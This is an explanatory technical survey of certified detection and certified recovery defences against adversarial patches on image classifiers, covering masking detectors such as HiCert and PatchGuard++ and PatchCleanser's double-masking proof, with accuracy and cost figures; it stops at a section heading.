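# Certified detection and certified recovery against adversarial patches

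## Adversarial patches and the two kinds of guarantee

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the picture whose pixels an attacker fully controls and sets to make the classifier return a wrong label. The standard physical example is a sticker on a road sign. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a 50 km/h sign that a traffic-sign classifier can label as a sign with a higher limit once it is patched. Stickers on signs are so ordinary that people read the sign anyway and nobody hurries to clean it, as *Minority Reports Defense* (McCoyd, Park and colleagues, 2020) points out.

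Most earlier work on fooling classifiers concerned faint changes to every pixel of an image. These changes work well on digital files but poorly in the physical world. *PatchCensor* (Huang, Ma and Li, 2023) lists the reasons: cameras miss small differences, printers reproduce them poorly, and an attacker can hardly repaint the whole background of a scene. An adversarial patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within its region.

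Defences that come with a proof offer one of two guarantees. Certified detection proves that a patch that causes a wrong label will also trigger an alert. Certified recovery proves that the system will return the correct label despite the patch.

### What the attacker may do

A proof needs stated limits on the attacker, which security researchers call a threat model. The usual one allows a single square patch of a known maximum size. The attacker may place it anywhere, fill it with anything, and plan the attack with full knowledge of the classifier, its weights and the defence. For a clean image x, write A(x) for the set of all images the attacker can make from it:

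A(x) = all images x′ that match x at every pixel outside some allowed patch region P.

Classifiers for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, usually take images of 224 by 224 pixels. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 2% of such an image. It fits in 193 × 193 = 37,249 positions, and in each position the attacker can set 1,024 pixels. No defender can test all the resulting images one by one, so a proof has to cover every possible setting of the patch's pixels at once.

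A proof against square patches also holds against any other shape that fits inside the square, because an attacker who controls a square can leave part of it untouched, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) observe in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*. It does not hold against a long thin strip of the same area, or against two separate patches. Defenders can widen the threat model to include these, but they can then certify fewer images. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) measured this drop for *PatchCleanser*, a recovery defence, on 500 ImageNet images. They could prove recovery for 68.2% of the images against a square covering 1% of the pixels, but for only 49.8% against a single rectangle of any shape up to that area. For two separate 1% squares the figure was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one 2% square.

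The assumed size of the patch matters as much as its shape. The proof doesn't cover patches larger than the defender assumed, but assuming a larger patch means fewer images can be certified. Published tests mostly assume square patches covering 1%, 2% or 3% of an ImageNet image, and *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) still uses those sizes.

### Why researchers turned to proofs

The first defences against patches had no proof of robustness and were later broken. Chiang and colleagues re-examined two of them, digital watermarking and local gradient smoothing. Digital watermarking blanked out dense regions of pixels to which the classifier's error was unusually sensitive. Local gradient smoothing damped regions where neighbouring pixel values changed sharply, as they tend to inside a patch.

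Both defences worked fairly well against attackers who ignored them. With a 42 by 42 pixel patch, the classifier kept 78% accuracy under smoothing and 56% under watermarking. When Chiang and colleagues let the attacker optimise the patch against each defence, accuracy fell to 14% and 13% respectively. These attackers could place patches only in the corners of the image, which is more restrictive than the standard threat model.

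The same paper contained the first certified defence against patches, which uses interval arithmetic. For a given patch position, each pixel inside the patch gets the full range of values from 0 to 1, and each pixel outside keeps its actual value. The verifier passes these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a lower and an upper bound on the score of every label. If the lower bound for the true label is at least as high as the upper bound for every other label, no patch in that position can change the answer. The verifier repeats the calculation for every position.

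This is a recovery guarantee, but it came with low accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, the best network labelled 47.8% of clean images correctly and provably labelled 30.3% correctly despite any 5 by 5 pixel patch. The method also needed special training, and Chiang and colleagues thought it unlikely to scale to ImageNet. Much of the later progress came from the simpler idea of covering the patch.

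### Masks that hide every possible patch

A masking defence uses an ordinary image classifier f, called the base classifier. It makes copies of the input image, blanks out a different rectangle, called a mask, in each copy, and runs f on each copy to get a label. We write x[M] for the copy of image x with mask M applied.

The defender does not know where the patch is, and so needs a covering mask set: a set of masks such that every allowed patch lies completely inside at least one of them. Partial overlap is not enough, since even a few surviving pixels still belong to the attacker. When a mask M does hide the whole patch, the masked copy of the patched image is identical, pixel for pixel, to the masked copy of the clean image:

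x′[M] = x[M], and therefore f(x′[M]) = f(x[M]).

The attacker cannot influence that one answer, and the defender can compute it in advance from the clean image, knowing only the patch's maximum size. The masking proofs rest on this equality.

How many masks does this take? Xiang and colleagues give a recipe with three inputs: the image side n, the patch side p, and the number k of mask positions the defender can afford along each axis. The distance s between neighbouring masks (the stride) and the side m of each mask are

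s = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up, and m = p + s − 1.

For n = 224, p = 32 and k = 6, the patch has 193 possible starting points along one axis. Six masks covering 32 starting points each would cover only 192, so the stride is 33 and the mask side is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The first five masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99 and 132, and the last starts at 160, flush with the far edge.

| Pixels the mask covers along one axis | Starting points of the patches it hides |
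|---|---|
| 0–63 | 0–32 |
| 33–96 | 33–65 |
| 66–129 | 66–98 |
| 99–162 | 99–131 |
| 132–195 | 132–164 |
| 160–223 | 160–192 |

The right-hand column covers every starting position from 0 to 192, so some mask hides the patch wherever it starts. The same argument applies separately horizontally and vertically. For example, a patch whose left edge is at pixel 50 and whose top edge is at pixel 170 lies inside the mask that starts at 33 across and 160 down. Six mask positions across and six down give 36 masks, which together cover all 37,249 patch positions.

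The defender needs fewer masked copies because each mask is larger than the patch. A 64 by 64 mask has four times the patch's area and removes about 8% of the picture. With only two positions per axis, the defender needs four masks, but each is 128 pixels wide and removes about a third of the picture, quite possibly including the object. Masks exactly as large as the patch remove as little as possible but require all 37,249 copies.

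Xiang and colleagues measured this trade-off on 5,000 ImageNet images, using sets of 4 to 36 masks. Their fastest configuration took 79 milliseconds per image and had a recovery proof for 44.3% of images. The configuration they tuned for accuracy took 672 milliseconds per image and had a recovery proof for 62.2%.

### The two definitions

A covering mask set is only one part of the defense. How the defender uses the labels of the masked copies depends on whether the goal is certified detection or certified recovery.

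In certified detection, the system has two outputs: a label f(x), and a decision on whether to raise an alert. Suppose x is a clean image with true label y. The system certifies x for detection if

for every x′ in A(x): if f(x′) ≠ y, then the system raises an alert on x′.

Certified detection guarantees that, for any allowed patch on a certified image, the defence will either predict the correct label or alert (Xiang and Mittal, 2021, *PatchGuard++*). Detectors usually certify an image through one-mask agreement, which checks that the label stays the same whichever single mask the defender applies.

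In certified recovery, the system returns a label g(x), which it works out from the masked copies and which may differ from the base classifier's own answer. It certifies x for recovery if

for every x′ in A(x): g(x′) = y.

For a certified 50 km/h sign, a recovery system must return "50 km/h" under every allowed patch, and it cannot raise an alert instead. A detection system may return either "50 km/h" or any answer with an alert. Even if an attacker makes the detector alert on every sign, its detection certificates still hold. The best-known way to get the recovery guarantee is double masking, which applies the masks in pairs.

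Some papers, including *CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024), write the recovery condition as g(x′) = g(x), which requires only that the label stay the same as on the clean image. When the clean image is classified correctly, this is equivalent to requiring the correct label.

Detection has a similar split, and there the choice has more consequences. The definition above requires the system to flag every wrong label. McCoyd and colleagues, Xiang and Mittal, and the 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues all aim at this. *PatchCensor* and *CrossCert* instead aim to flag every changed label:

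for every x′ in A(x): if f(x′) ≠ f(x), then the system raises an alert on x′.

If the base classifier labels the clean image correctly, then f(x) = y and the two conditions are the same. They differ when the classifier mislabels the clean image. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a cliff warning sign that the classifier labels as a no-limit sign, and on which the detector raises an alert. An attacker adds a patch that removes the alert without changing the wrong label. The changed-label condition permits this because the label is the same, but the car now receives a wrong label without warning. Conversely, if a patch happens to correct a wrong label, a changed-label certificate requires an alert.

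The wrong-label version is the better target for safety, but it is hard to meet on misclassified images. In an ImageNet test by Zhou and colleagues, the base classifier mislabelled 8,751 of 50,000 clean images. An ordinary one-mask detector can certify an image against wrong labels only if all of the image's masked copies receive the true label, and only one of the mislabelled images met that condition.

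### From certificates to percentages

Both definitions contain the true label y, so a developer can check them only on images whose label is known. The developer runs the certification check on each image in a labelled test set of clean images, then reports clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that receive the correct label. Certified accuracy is the share of all test images that receive the correct label and also carry the certificate, so it can't exceed clean accuracy. It means little unless the reader knows whether the certificate is for detection or recovery. Misclassified images never count towards certified accuracy, so the choice between the wrong-label and changed-label definitions does not affect it.

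For a 2% patch on ImageNet, Xiang and colleagues report 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy for recovery. Their defence will label at least 62.1% of those test images correctly whatever an attacker within the threat model does. Establishing this bound doesn't require running an attack, and no future attack within the threat model can lower it.

The figure is a lower bound because the check assumes the worst case. Another 21.8% of the images received the correct label but no certificate. An attacker could break some of these, while others may be safe even though the check cannot prove it. Actual attacks give an upper bound, since each successful one shows that an image is vulnerable. In a CIFAR-10 comparison from the 2020 paper by Chiang and colleagues, certified accuracy averaged 24.9% over three networks, and accuracy under a real attack on a sample of 400 images averaged 29.1%.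 The true figure should be between the two or near them.

The percentage is measured on a test set. It is only an estimate for new pictures of the same kind and does not certify any one of them. A deployed system receives each picture without its true label or any record of whether someone has already patched it. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *MRCert* that existing recovery defences mainly certify clean images before deployment; certificates for individual live inputs need a separate argument.

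Authors also disagree about whether an alert on a clean image should lower clean accuracy. McCoyd and colleagues count the alert as an error because the system does not classify the image. Zhou and colleagues (2025) count only whether the label is correct. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, their base classifier labels 82.5% of clean images correctly, and a plain one-mask detector raises an alert on 16.0% of those. They report a clean accuracy of 82.5%, but it would be 69.3% under McCoyd and colleagues' rule. The detector's certified accuracy is also 69.3%, so the gap between clean and certified accuracy is 13.2 percentage points under Zhou and colleagues' rule and zero under McCoyd and colleagues' rule.

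## Building a certified detector and setting its alert threshold

The simplest certified detector needs only a base classifier, a covering mask set and one rule. When a picture arrives, the detector gets the base classifier's label for the whole picture and for each masked copy. If every copy receives the same label as the whole picture, the detector stays silent and the system uses that label. A single different label is enough for an alert:

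alert on x if f(x[M]) ≠ f(x) for at least one mask M.

This rule does not use the true label, so the detector can apply it to live images. With 36 masks, the detector runs the classifier 37 times. In their 2025 paper, Zhou and colleagues measured 155 milliseconds per image with 36 masks and 20 milliseconds with four larger ones, compared with 4 milliseconds for the classifier alone.

The certificate comes from a separate check, which the developer runs on labelled clean images:

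certify x if f(x[M]) = y for every mask M.

This is one-mask agreement, with the added requirement that the label the copies agree on is the true one.

### Why a harmful patch must cause a disagreement

Take a certified image x and suppose an attacker has found a patched version x′ that the classifier labels wrongly, so f(x′) ≠ y. Some mask M in the covering set hides the whole patch and makes the masked copies of x and x′ identical, so

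f(x′[M]) = f(x[M]) = y.

The label of the whole patched picture is not y, so it differs from the label of this masked copy, and the detector alerts.

Suppose a patch makes the classifier label an image of a 50 km/h sign "100 km/h". The classifier still labels the masked copy that hides the patch "50 km/h", even if the attacker controls the labels of the other 35 masked copies. The attacker can remove this disagreement only by letting the classifier label the unmasked image "50 km/h" too, in which case the attack has failed.

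The proof needs no assumption about the classifier's design or the attacker's method, but it requires the classifier to give every masked copy of the clean image the true label. Suppose the classifier labels one masked copy of the clean 50 km/h sign "100 km/h". The attacker can put the patch under that mask and try to make the classifier label every other copy, and the unmasked image, "100 km/h" as well. If this works, all the labels agree on the wrong answer and the detector raises no alert. Zhou and colleagues show a real case of this with a sign from GTSRB, a German traffic-sign dataset.

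### From Minority Reports to ViP

In 2020, McCoyd and colleagues built the first detector of this kind, Minority Reports, which has a less strict alert rule. Its mask is two pixels wider than the patch and moves one pixel at a time, so it hides the patch at every position in a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring mask positions. The detector averages each label's confidence over each such block, leaving out the lowest score, and alerts only if two different labels each reach a chosen threshold in some block. A stray error on one masked copy therefore does not cause an alert.

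Moving the mask pixel by pixel is practical on small pictures but not on large ones. *ScaleCert*, a 2021 paper by Han, Xu and colleagues, reports that checking one ImageNet picture for a 2% patch requires about 36,481 masked copies, or 49 seconds on a data-centre graphics processor.

PatchGuard++, which Xiang and Mittal published in 2021, reduces this computation by masking inside the network. Each internal feature depends on a window of only 33 by 33 pixels, so a small patch can corrupt only a limited block of features. The detector computes the features once and then slides its mask over the feature map, which is much smaller than the image. But no single feature covers a whole object, which lowers accuracy on ImageNet.

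ScaleCert uses an ordinary network but keeps only the strongest activations in an early layer. The detector then needs to test fewer than 100 masks, those that touch the parts of the picture that produced these activations. Han and colleagues reported 55.4% certified accuracy for detection on ImageNet against a 2% patch. They cautioned that the method may not handle rare images that violate its assumptions. Zhou and colleagues class its guarantee as weaker than a deterministic proof.

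PatchCensor applied the idea to vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into tiles and pass information between them through a mechanism called attention. It hides a tile by blocking the other tiles' attention to it, so a developer can use a pretrained network without further training. With tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, a 32-pixel patch can touch at most 3 by 3 tiles, and a mask of that size can go in 144 positions on the 14 by 14 grid. Huang and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 69.4% in their comparison with other methods, though their abstract gives 67.1%.

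In 2022 Li, Zhang and Xie, in *ViP*, kept the agreement rule and changed the network. They used a masked autoencoder, a transformer that learns by filling in missing tiles, and reached 74.6%. Their results show how much depends on the base classifier:

| Network, with the same agreement rule | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy for detection, patches of 18 to 33 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Original vision transformer (PatchCensor) | 81.8% | 67.2% |
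| DeiT, a transformer trained with more data augmentation | 81.9% | 71.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.7% | 74.6% |

The first two networks are almost equally accurate on unmasked pictures, but the second certifies 4.2 percentage points more. A developer choosing a base classifier should therefore test candidates on masked pictures too.

Li and colleagues also stated a more general form of the theorem, which holds for any collection of classifiers as long as, for every allowed attack, at least one of them gives the same answer as on the clean image. This let them certify images against two separate patches, but they could certify only 33.3% of ImageNet images when each patch could be up to 33 pixels wide. They also tried using full-height strips as masks, so that far fewer masks were needed. For patches of up to 17 pixels, strips reduced the time per image from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds but lowered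 certified accuracy from 77.7% to 74.5%.

Comparing masked copies with the whole image is still the standard approach. Zhou and colleagues describe masking-based detection the same way in their 2026 paper on recovery.

### The detector that always alerts

Certified detection does not limit alerts when the predicted label is correct, so a developer can add alerts to a detector without invalidating any of its certificates. A detector that alerts on every picture is useless, but it has a valid certificate for every picture, and its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy if clean accuracy ignores alerts.

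Certified accuracy for detection should therefore be reported with a second figure, usually the false alert ratio. This is the share of correctly classified clean images on which the detector raises an alert.

When the classifier labels a clean image correctly, the plain detector certifies the image and raises no alert if every masked copy also receives the correct label y. Otherwise, it flags the image and cannot certify it. The false alert ratio is therefore 1 minus the ratio of certified to clean accuracy, which gives the 16.0% already mentioned for ImageNet.

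On GTSRB, Zhou and colleagues measured 97.5% clean accuracy and 74.3% certified accuracy for the plain detector against a 2% patch. This gives a false alert ratio of about 24%, so even with a very accurate traffic-sign classifier, the detector would flag nearly a quarter of the correctly classified clean signs.

McCoyd and colleagues count an image as certified only if the detector raises no alert on the clean version, so a detector that always alerts would score zero. Zhou and colleagues count certified images whether or not the detector alerts on the clean version. Readers comparing percentages across papers therefore have to check which convention each paper uses.

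### Ignoring disagreement at low confidence

A classifier returns a confidence along with its label, a number between 0 and 1. Write c(x) for the confidence of the label f(x). Masked copies of clean pictures sometimes get a wrong label with low confidence, and these cause many of the false alerts. PatchGuard++ ignores them. It sets a threshold τ and uses the rule

alert on x if, for at least one mask M, f(x[M]) ≠ f(x) and c(x[M]) > τ.

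The certificate has to become stricter to match. If the copy that hides the patch has the true label but low confidence, the detector will ignore that copy, and with it the only evidence that the attacker cannot touch. The developer must therefore check that every masked copy is both correct and confident:

certify x if, for every mask M, f(x[M]) = y and c(x[M]) > τ.

The earlier proof then still applies. The model predicts the true label with confidence above τ on the copy that hides the patch, so the detector counts that prediction, which differs from any wrong label.

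A higher threshold gives fewer alerts and fewer certificates. Xiang and Mittal measured both effects on ImageNet with a 2% patch, counting an alert on a clean image as an error. Clean accuracy was 62.9% and certified accuracy was 28.0% at a threshold of 0.8, compared with 60.9% and 39.0% at 0.5, and 56.1% and 45.4% at 0.3. Each reduction in the threshold gained more certified accuracy than it lost in clean accuracy, but the second gained less and lost more than the first.

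The threshold in Minority Reports (McCoyd et al.) also trades clean accuracy against certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with a 5 by 5 patch, one setting gives 78.8% clean and 77.6% certified accuracy, while another gives 92.4% clean and 43.8% certified.

Zhou and colleagues later ran the PatchGuard++ rule on a masked autoencoder, a much stronger network than the original. At a threshold of 0.8, the false alert ratio was 0.7%, compared with 16.0% for the plain detector, but certified accuracy fell to 42.4%.

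### Alerting on agreement at low confidence

HiCert, the detector that Zhou and colleagues proposed in December 2025, uses confidence for the opposite purpose. It keeps all the alerts of the plain detector and adds more. It alerts on x if at least one masked copy meets either of these conditions:

- its label differs from that of the whole picture: f(x[M]) ≠ f(x);
- its label is the same but its confidence is low: f(x[M]) = f(x) and c(x[M]) < τ.

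In exchange, the certificate no longer requires every masked copy to be correct. A copy may have a wrong label if its confidence is low:

certify x if c(x[M]) < τ for every mask M with f(x[M]) ≠ y.

The proof relies on the attacker being unable to change anything about the copy that hides the patch, including the model's confidence on it. Let x be a certified image, x′ a patched version with a wrong label, and M the mask that hides the patch.

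If the clean copy x[M] gets the true label, so does x′[M]. The label of the whole patched picture is wrong, so it differs from the label of x′[M], and the detector alerts as before.

If the clean copy x[M] has a wrong label, the certificate ensures that its confidence is below τ, and x′[M] has the same label and confidence. If the attacker gives the whole picture a different label from x′[M], the disagreement triggers an alert. If the labels match, the copy agrees with low confidence, which triggers the new alert.

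In the earlier sign example, one masked copy is labeled "100 km/h". Suppose the confidence of that label is 0.6. An attacker who hides the patch under that mask and gets "100 km/h" everywhere else defeats the plain detector. HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 still alerts, because that copy's confidence stays at 0.6 whatever the patch contains.

The same rule can certify images that the classifier gets wrong even without a patch. On a certified image, no patch can suppress the alert while leaving the label wrong. The detector therefore also alerts on the clean image, since the attacker may leave it unchanged. At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert certifies 67.6% of the misclassified ImageNet images, whereas the plain detector certifies almost none.

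Raising the threshold τ produces more alerts and more certificates in HiCert, but fewer of both in PatchGuard++. At τ = 0, HiCert is the plain detector. At τ = 1, as Zhou and colleagues point out, it certifies every image and alerts on every image. The detector is useless at that setting.

### What the extra certificates cost

The ImageNet results below all come from Zhou and colleagues and use the same masked autoencoder, the same 36 masks and a 2% patch. Clean accuracy, which ignores alerts here, is 82.5% in every row. The last column gives the share of all test images that are classified correctly, have a detection certificate, and trigger no alert when clean.

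| Detector | Certified accuracy for detection | False alert ratio | Certified and silent when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 42.4% |
| PatchGuard++ rule, τ = 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 61.4% |
| Plain one-mask agreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| HiCert, τ = 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

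HiCert's certified accuracy rises with the threshold, but the share in the last column falls. HiCert cannot add images to that last group, because it flags every image that the plain detector flags. The plain detector already flagged the clean version of every correctly classified image that gains a certificate. With the certificate, an attacker can no longer use a patch to remove that alert and substitute a wrong label.

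At a threshold of 0.8, 12.7% of all test images gain this protection. However, HiCert also flags images that the plain detector certified without an alert, and these make up 26.9% of all test images.

At the same threshold, HiCert and the PatchGuard++ rule have the same share of images in the last column. They differ on images with some low-confidence masked copies but no confident disagreement. At τ = 0.8, these make up another 39.6% of the test set, all correctly classified. HiCert flags and certifies these images, while PatchGuard++ does neither.

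As alerts increase, the gains in certified accuracy quickly shrink. Moving from the plain detector to HiCert with a threshold of 0.5 raises certified accuracy by 8.6 percentage points and lowers the last column by 7.9 points. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.4 points of certified accuracy and lowers the last column by 28.7. On a test set of 50,000 images, this change certifies about 200 more correctly classified images but flags over 14,000 more.

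Zhou and colleagues stress that HiCert shrinks the gap between clean and certified accuracy to 0.1 percentage points (82.5% minus 82.4%), from 9.1 points for *ViP*. They get this result at τ = 0.9, where the detector flags five out of every six clean images that the classifier gets right. A detector that always alerts would reduce the gap to zero, so the 0.1-point figure is little evidence of HiCert's usefulness. The results at τ = 0.5 are better evidence.

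Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the false alerts but argue that safety normally comes before utility in safety-critical work. They cite earthquake warning systems with many false alarms and maintenance that interrupts nuclear power plants. They also note that any correctly classified image without a certificate may have a harmful version that triggers no alert. At a threshold of 0.8, only 0.5% of test images are correctly classified but uncertified, compared with 13.2% for the plain detector.

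This argument is reasonable where an alert leads to a safe and practical response, such as a second inspection at a checkpoint. It is weaker for a car that hands control back to the driver, which is the example Xiang and Mittal use to motivate detection. If the ImageNet rate at 0.8 carried over to road signs, the car would hand back control at almost half the signs it had read correctly.

### Choosing a threshold

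For HiCert on ImageNet, changing the threshold between 0 and 0.4 makes little difference. Alerts and certificates both rise steadily between 0.4 and 0.8, and the false alert ratio climbs sharply above 0.8. Zhou and colleagues suggest 0.8 for safety-critical uses and a lower value where false alerts matter more.

A developer should not copy the alert threshold from one network to another, because different networks' confidence scores are evidently not on the same scale. At a threshold of 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy exceeded the plain detector's by 12.7 percentage points on the masked autoencoder, 5.2 points on an ordinary vision transformer (70.1% against 64.9%), and 17.7 points on ResNet-50, an older convolutional network (73.6% against 55.9%).

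The threat model also affects the choice, and here certified accuracy alone can mislead. Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert on 5,000 ImageNet images against attackers who control 1% of the pixels in total:

| Allowed patches, 1% of the pixels in total | Certified accuracy for detection | False alert ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One square | 82.0% | 47.1% |
| One rectangle of any shape | 81.1% | 55.6% |
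| Two squares | 80.2% | 61.2% |

Protecting against two patches barely lowers certified accuracy, but it produces 14 more false alerts for every 100 correctly classified clean images. False alerts rise because the detector has to mask more of each image, so more of the masked copies get low confidence or a different label.

Some images remain uncertified even at a threshold of 0.9, because the classifier mislabels them with high confidence when they are masked. In a photograph of a combination lock, when the mask covers the dial, the classifier returns "padlock" with confidence 0.95, which fairly describes what remains visible. Another image is labeled "flagpole" but also contains a church, and when the mask hides the flag, the classifier returns "church" with confidence 0.96. No sensible confidence threshold will fix these cases. The padlock case might improve if the detector could use more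 of the area under the mask, since masks are larger than patches and hide some untouched pixels. The church case occurs because the classifier can return only one label for an image of two things.

### A test with real patches

Zhou and colleagues also attacked the detectors, which they believe nobody had done before for certified detection. They took 500 images from each of three datasets and tried patches of 32, 64 and 96 pixels. For each image, the attack used 80 random starting points and adjusted the patch 150 times from each one, using the base classifier's gradients to find changes that would make the classifier err. After every adjustment, they checked whether the image had a wrong label and no alert. If this happened even once, they counted it as a failure of the detector on that image.

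In the highlighted ImageNet comparison, HiCert with a threshold of 0.8 withstood the attack on 94% of the images, compared with 67.2% for the plain detector and under 50% for the PatchGuard++ rule at the same threshold.

The attack used full access to the base classifier but no information about the detectors, so it was not designed to avoid alerts. An attacker who tried to avoid them could probably break more images, but only those without a certificate. For 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, 30.7% of all images lack a certificate under the plain detector and 6.2% under HiCert at 0.8, including misclassified images.

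Even this uninformed attack succeeded on almost all of the ImageNet images that the plain detector could not certify at 32 pixels, so certified accuracy is a fairly exact measure of the detector's strength there. On GTSRB, the attack succeeded on little more than a quarter of the uncertified images, so certified accuracy may understate how well the plain detector protects traffic signs.

Like certified accuracy, the test does not penalize false alerts, so a detector that always alerts would have withstood every attack. HiCert's 94% should be read alongside its 48.6% false alert ratio on clean ImageNet images at the same threshold with a 2% patch.

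## Building a certified recovery scheme with double masking

A detector can stop as soon as two masked copies of a picture receive different labels, but a recovery system must choose one of the labels. At least one mask hides the whole patch, so the attacker cannot control the label of that copy, but the defender does not know which copy it is. Choosing the most common label is unsafe because a patch may lie fully inside only one of 36 masks, and the attacker may then control the labels of the other 35 copies. Choosing the label that differs from the rest is also unsafe because the attacker can change a single label and leave most of the others correct.

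PatchCleanser, the recovery defence by Xiang and colleagues, resolves the disagreement by masking the image again. If the first mask already covers the patch, a second mask only hides a little more of a clean image, so the label should stay the same. If the patch is still visible, one of the second masks will cover it, and the label will probably change.

### The algorithm

Write x[M₁, M₂] for the copy of image x with masks M₁ and M₂ both applied. Double masking, the algorithm inside PatchCleanser, works as follows:

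1. Run the base classifier f on x[M] for every mask M in the covering set. If all the labels are the same, return that label (the agreement exit).
2. Otherwise, call the most frequent label the majority label, and call every mask that produced some other label a dissenter.
3. Take the dissenters one at a time. For a dissenter M₁, run f on x[M₁, M₂] for every mask M₂ in the set. If all these copies receive the same label, return it (the dissenter exit). If they do not, discard this dissenter and try the next.
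4. If no dissenter passes, return the majority label (the majority exit).

In step 3, M₂ runs through the whole set, including M₁. Applying M₁ a second time changes nothing, so that copy keeps its dissenting label from the first round. If the second round is unanimous, every copy must therefore have that label. Unlike the detector, double masking never uses the label of the unmasked picture.

### An example with four masks

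Suppose a classifier reads a 50 km/h sign using four large overlapping masks, A, B, C and D, one for each corner of the picture. It labels the clean sign "50" under every mask and every pair of masks. An attacker who wants the answer "100" places a patch that only mask A hides completely. The attacker also plants a decoy, so the first round gives "50" for A, "80" for B, and "100" for C and D.

The majority label is "100", and A and B are the dissenters. Suppose the algorithm happens to test B first:

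| First mask | Second mask A | Second mask B | Second mask C | Second mask D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 50 | 80 | 80 | 80 | Discard B |
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Return "50" |

The attacker can set three of the labels in the first row, but not the label under masks B and A together, because A hides the patch. That label is "50", which eliminates the decoy. In the second row, mask A hides the patch throughout, so every label is "50" and the algorithm returns "50", even though only one of the four first-round labels was correct.

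A more cautious attacker might change only the label under D to "100" and leave the other three at "50". The majority label is then "50", and D is the only mask that gives a different one. The copy masked with both D and A still receives "50", so D fails the second round and the algorithm returns the majority label, "50".

### Two-mask correctness and the proof

The example assumed that the classifier labels the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. Xiang and colleagues call this two-mask correctness:

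f(x[M₁, M₂]) = y for all masks M₁ and M₂ in the set.

M₁ and M₂ may be the same mask, so the condition requires correct predictions under each mask alone, as the detector's certificate does, and also under every pair. The theorem is that if the mask set covers every allowed patch and a clean image x has two-mask correctness, then double masking returns the true label y for every patched version x′.

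For the proof, let M\* be a mask that hides the whole patch. Applying M\* makes x′ and x identical, with or without a second mask. The classifier therefore assigns the label y to every copy of x′ masked with M\*. We can now check each exit in turn.

At the agreement exit, all the first-round labels are the same. One of them is the label of x′[M\*], which is y, so the agreed label is y.

At the dissenter exit, suppose a dissenter M₁ has a wrong label. Its second round includes the copy x′[M₁, M\*], which receives the label y. The second-round labels therefore disagree and the algorithm discards M₁, so only a dissenter with the label y can pass.

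At the majority exit, suppose the majority label is wrong. Then M\*, whose label is y, must be one of the dissenters. Every copy in its second round includes M\* and receives y, so M\* would have passed, and the algorithm would have returned y before reaching this exit. If it does reach this exit, the majority label must be y. (The printed proof in the PatchCleanser paper names the majority exit at this point where it means the dissenter exit, but the argument is sound.)

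The proof depends only on the labels f outputs, so double masking works with any image classifier. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends it to classifiers that return several labels per image.

Xiang and colleagues also tested PatchCleanser with real attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, 63.6% of which had a certificate. Patches optimised against the undefended classifier reduced its accuracy to 1.7%, but accuracy with PatchCleanser was 77.2%. Doubling the optimisation steps and trying ten patch positions instead of one lowered PatchCleanser's accuracy to 69.9%. Attacks aimed at the defence might lower it further, but not below 63.6%.

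### What certification and inference cost

The order of two masks does not matter, so 36 masks give 630 different pairs. With the 36 single masks, the developer has to check 666 labels for each image, and if any of them is wrong, the image is not certified. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) give this count in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*. The certification loop in the PatchCleanser paper runs through all 36 × 36 = 1,296 ordered pairs, nearly half of them duplicates. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues report that PatchCleanser needs 38 to 40 hours to certify the 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set, or a little under three seconds per image.

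Protecting against two patches takes much more computation. The defender has to treat every pair of masks as one mask, so the certificate requires correct labels under every combination of up to four masks. With 36 masks, there are 66,711 such combinations.

Certification happens before deployment, so its running time may not matter much, but inference happens on every picture. If all the first-round predictions match, as they usually do on clean pictures, the algorithm stops after 36 classifier runs. Each prediction that differs from the majority adds up to 35 new runs. In the worst case the number of runs grows with the square of the number of masks, although a system that stores its results never needs more than 666. An attacker can force extra rounds by making the predictions on many masked copies differ, so a system with a deadline should allow time for the worst case.

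In 2022, Xiang and colleagues reported running times of 672 milliseconds per picture for the accurate setting and 79 milliseconds for the fast one. They processed one picture at a time on a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card, on which the undefended vision transformer took 16.7 milliseconds. The accurate setting therefore took about as long as 40 runs of the classifier, which suggests that second rounds were rare. On the newer hardware in Zhou and colleagues' 2025 tests, each run took 4 milliseconds, so all 666 runs would take about 2.7 seconds. The masked copies within a round do not depend on one another, so several processors can share them.

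Xiang and colleagues also describe challenger masking, whose worst-case computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks. It begins with the same first round. If the labels differ, the algorithm picks one mask at random as the candidate and another mask with a different label as the challenger, then runs the classifier on the copy with both masks applied. If the result matches the challenger's label, the algorithm discards the candidate and makes the challenger the new candidate. Otherwise, it discards the challenger. It repeats this process until only one label is left, which it returns.

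Each contest removes one mask, so 36 masks need at most 36 + 35 = 71 runs. The certificate is again two-mask correctness. Every pair that includes the patch-hiding mask receives the true label, so that mask can never lose. The drawback is lower clean accuracy. A wrong label can win a contest because of a single two-mask copy, whereas double masking accepts a dissenting prediction only if all 36 of its second-round copies agree. Double masking is therefore less likely to replace a correct majority label with a wrong one on clean pictures without a certificate. Xiang and colleagues preferred double masking for this reason. Their vision transformer with double masking lost only 0.9 percentage points of clean accuracy on ImageNet compared with the undefended network.

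### Voting over small pieces

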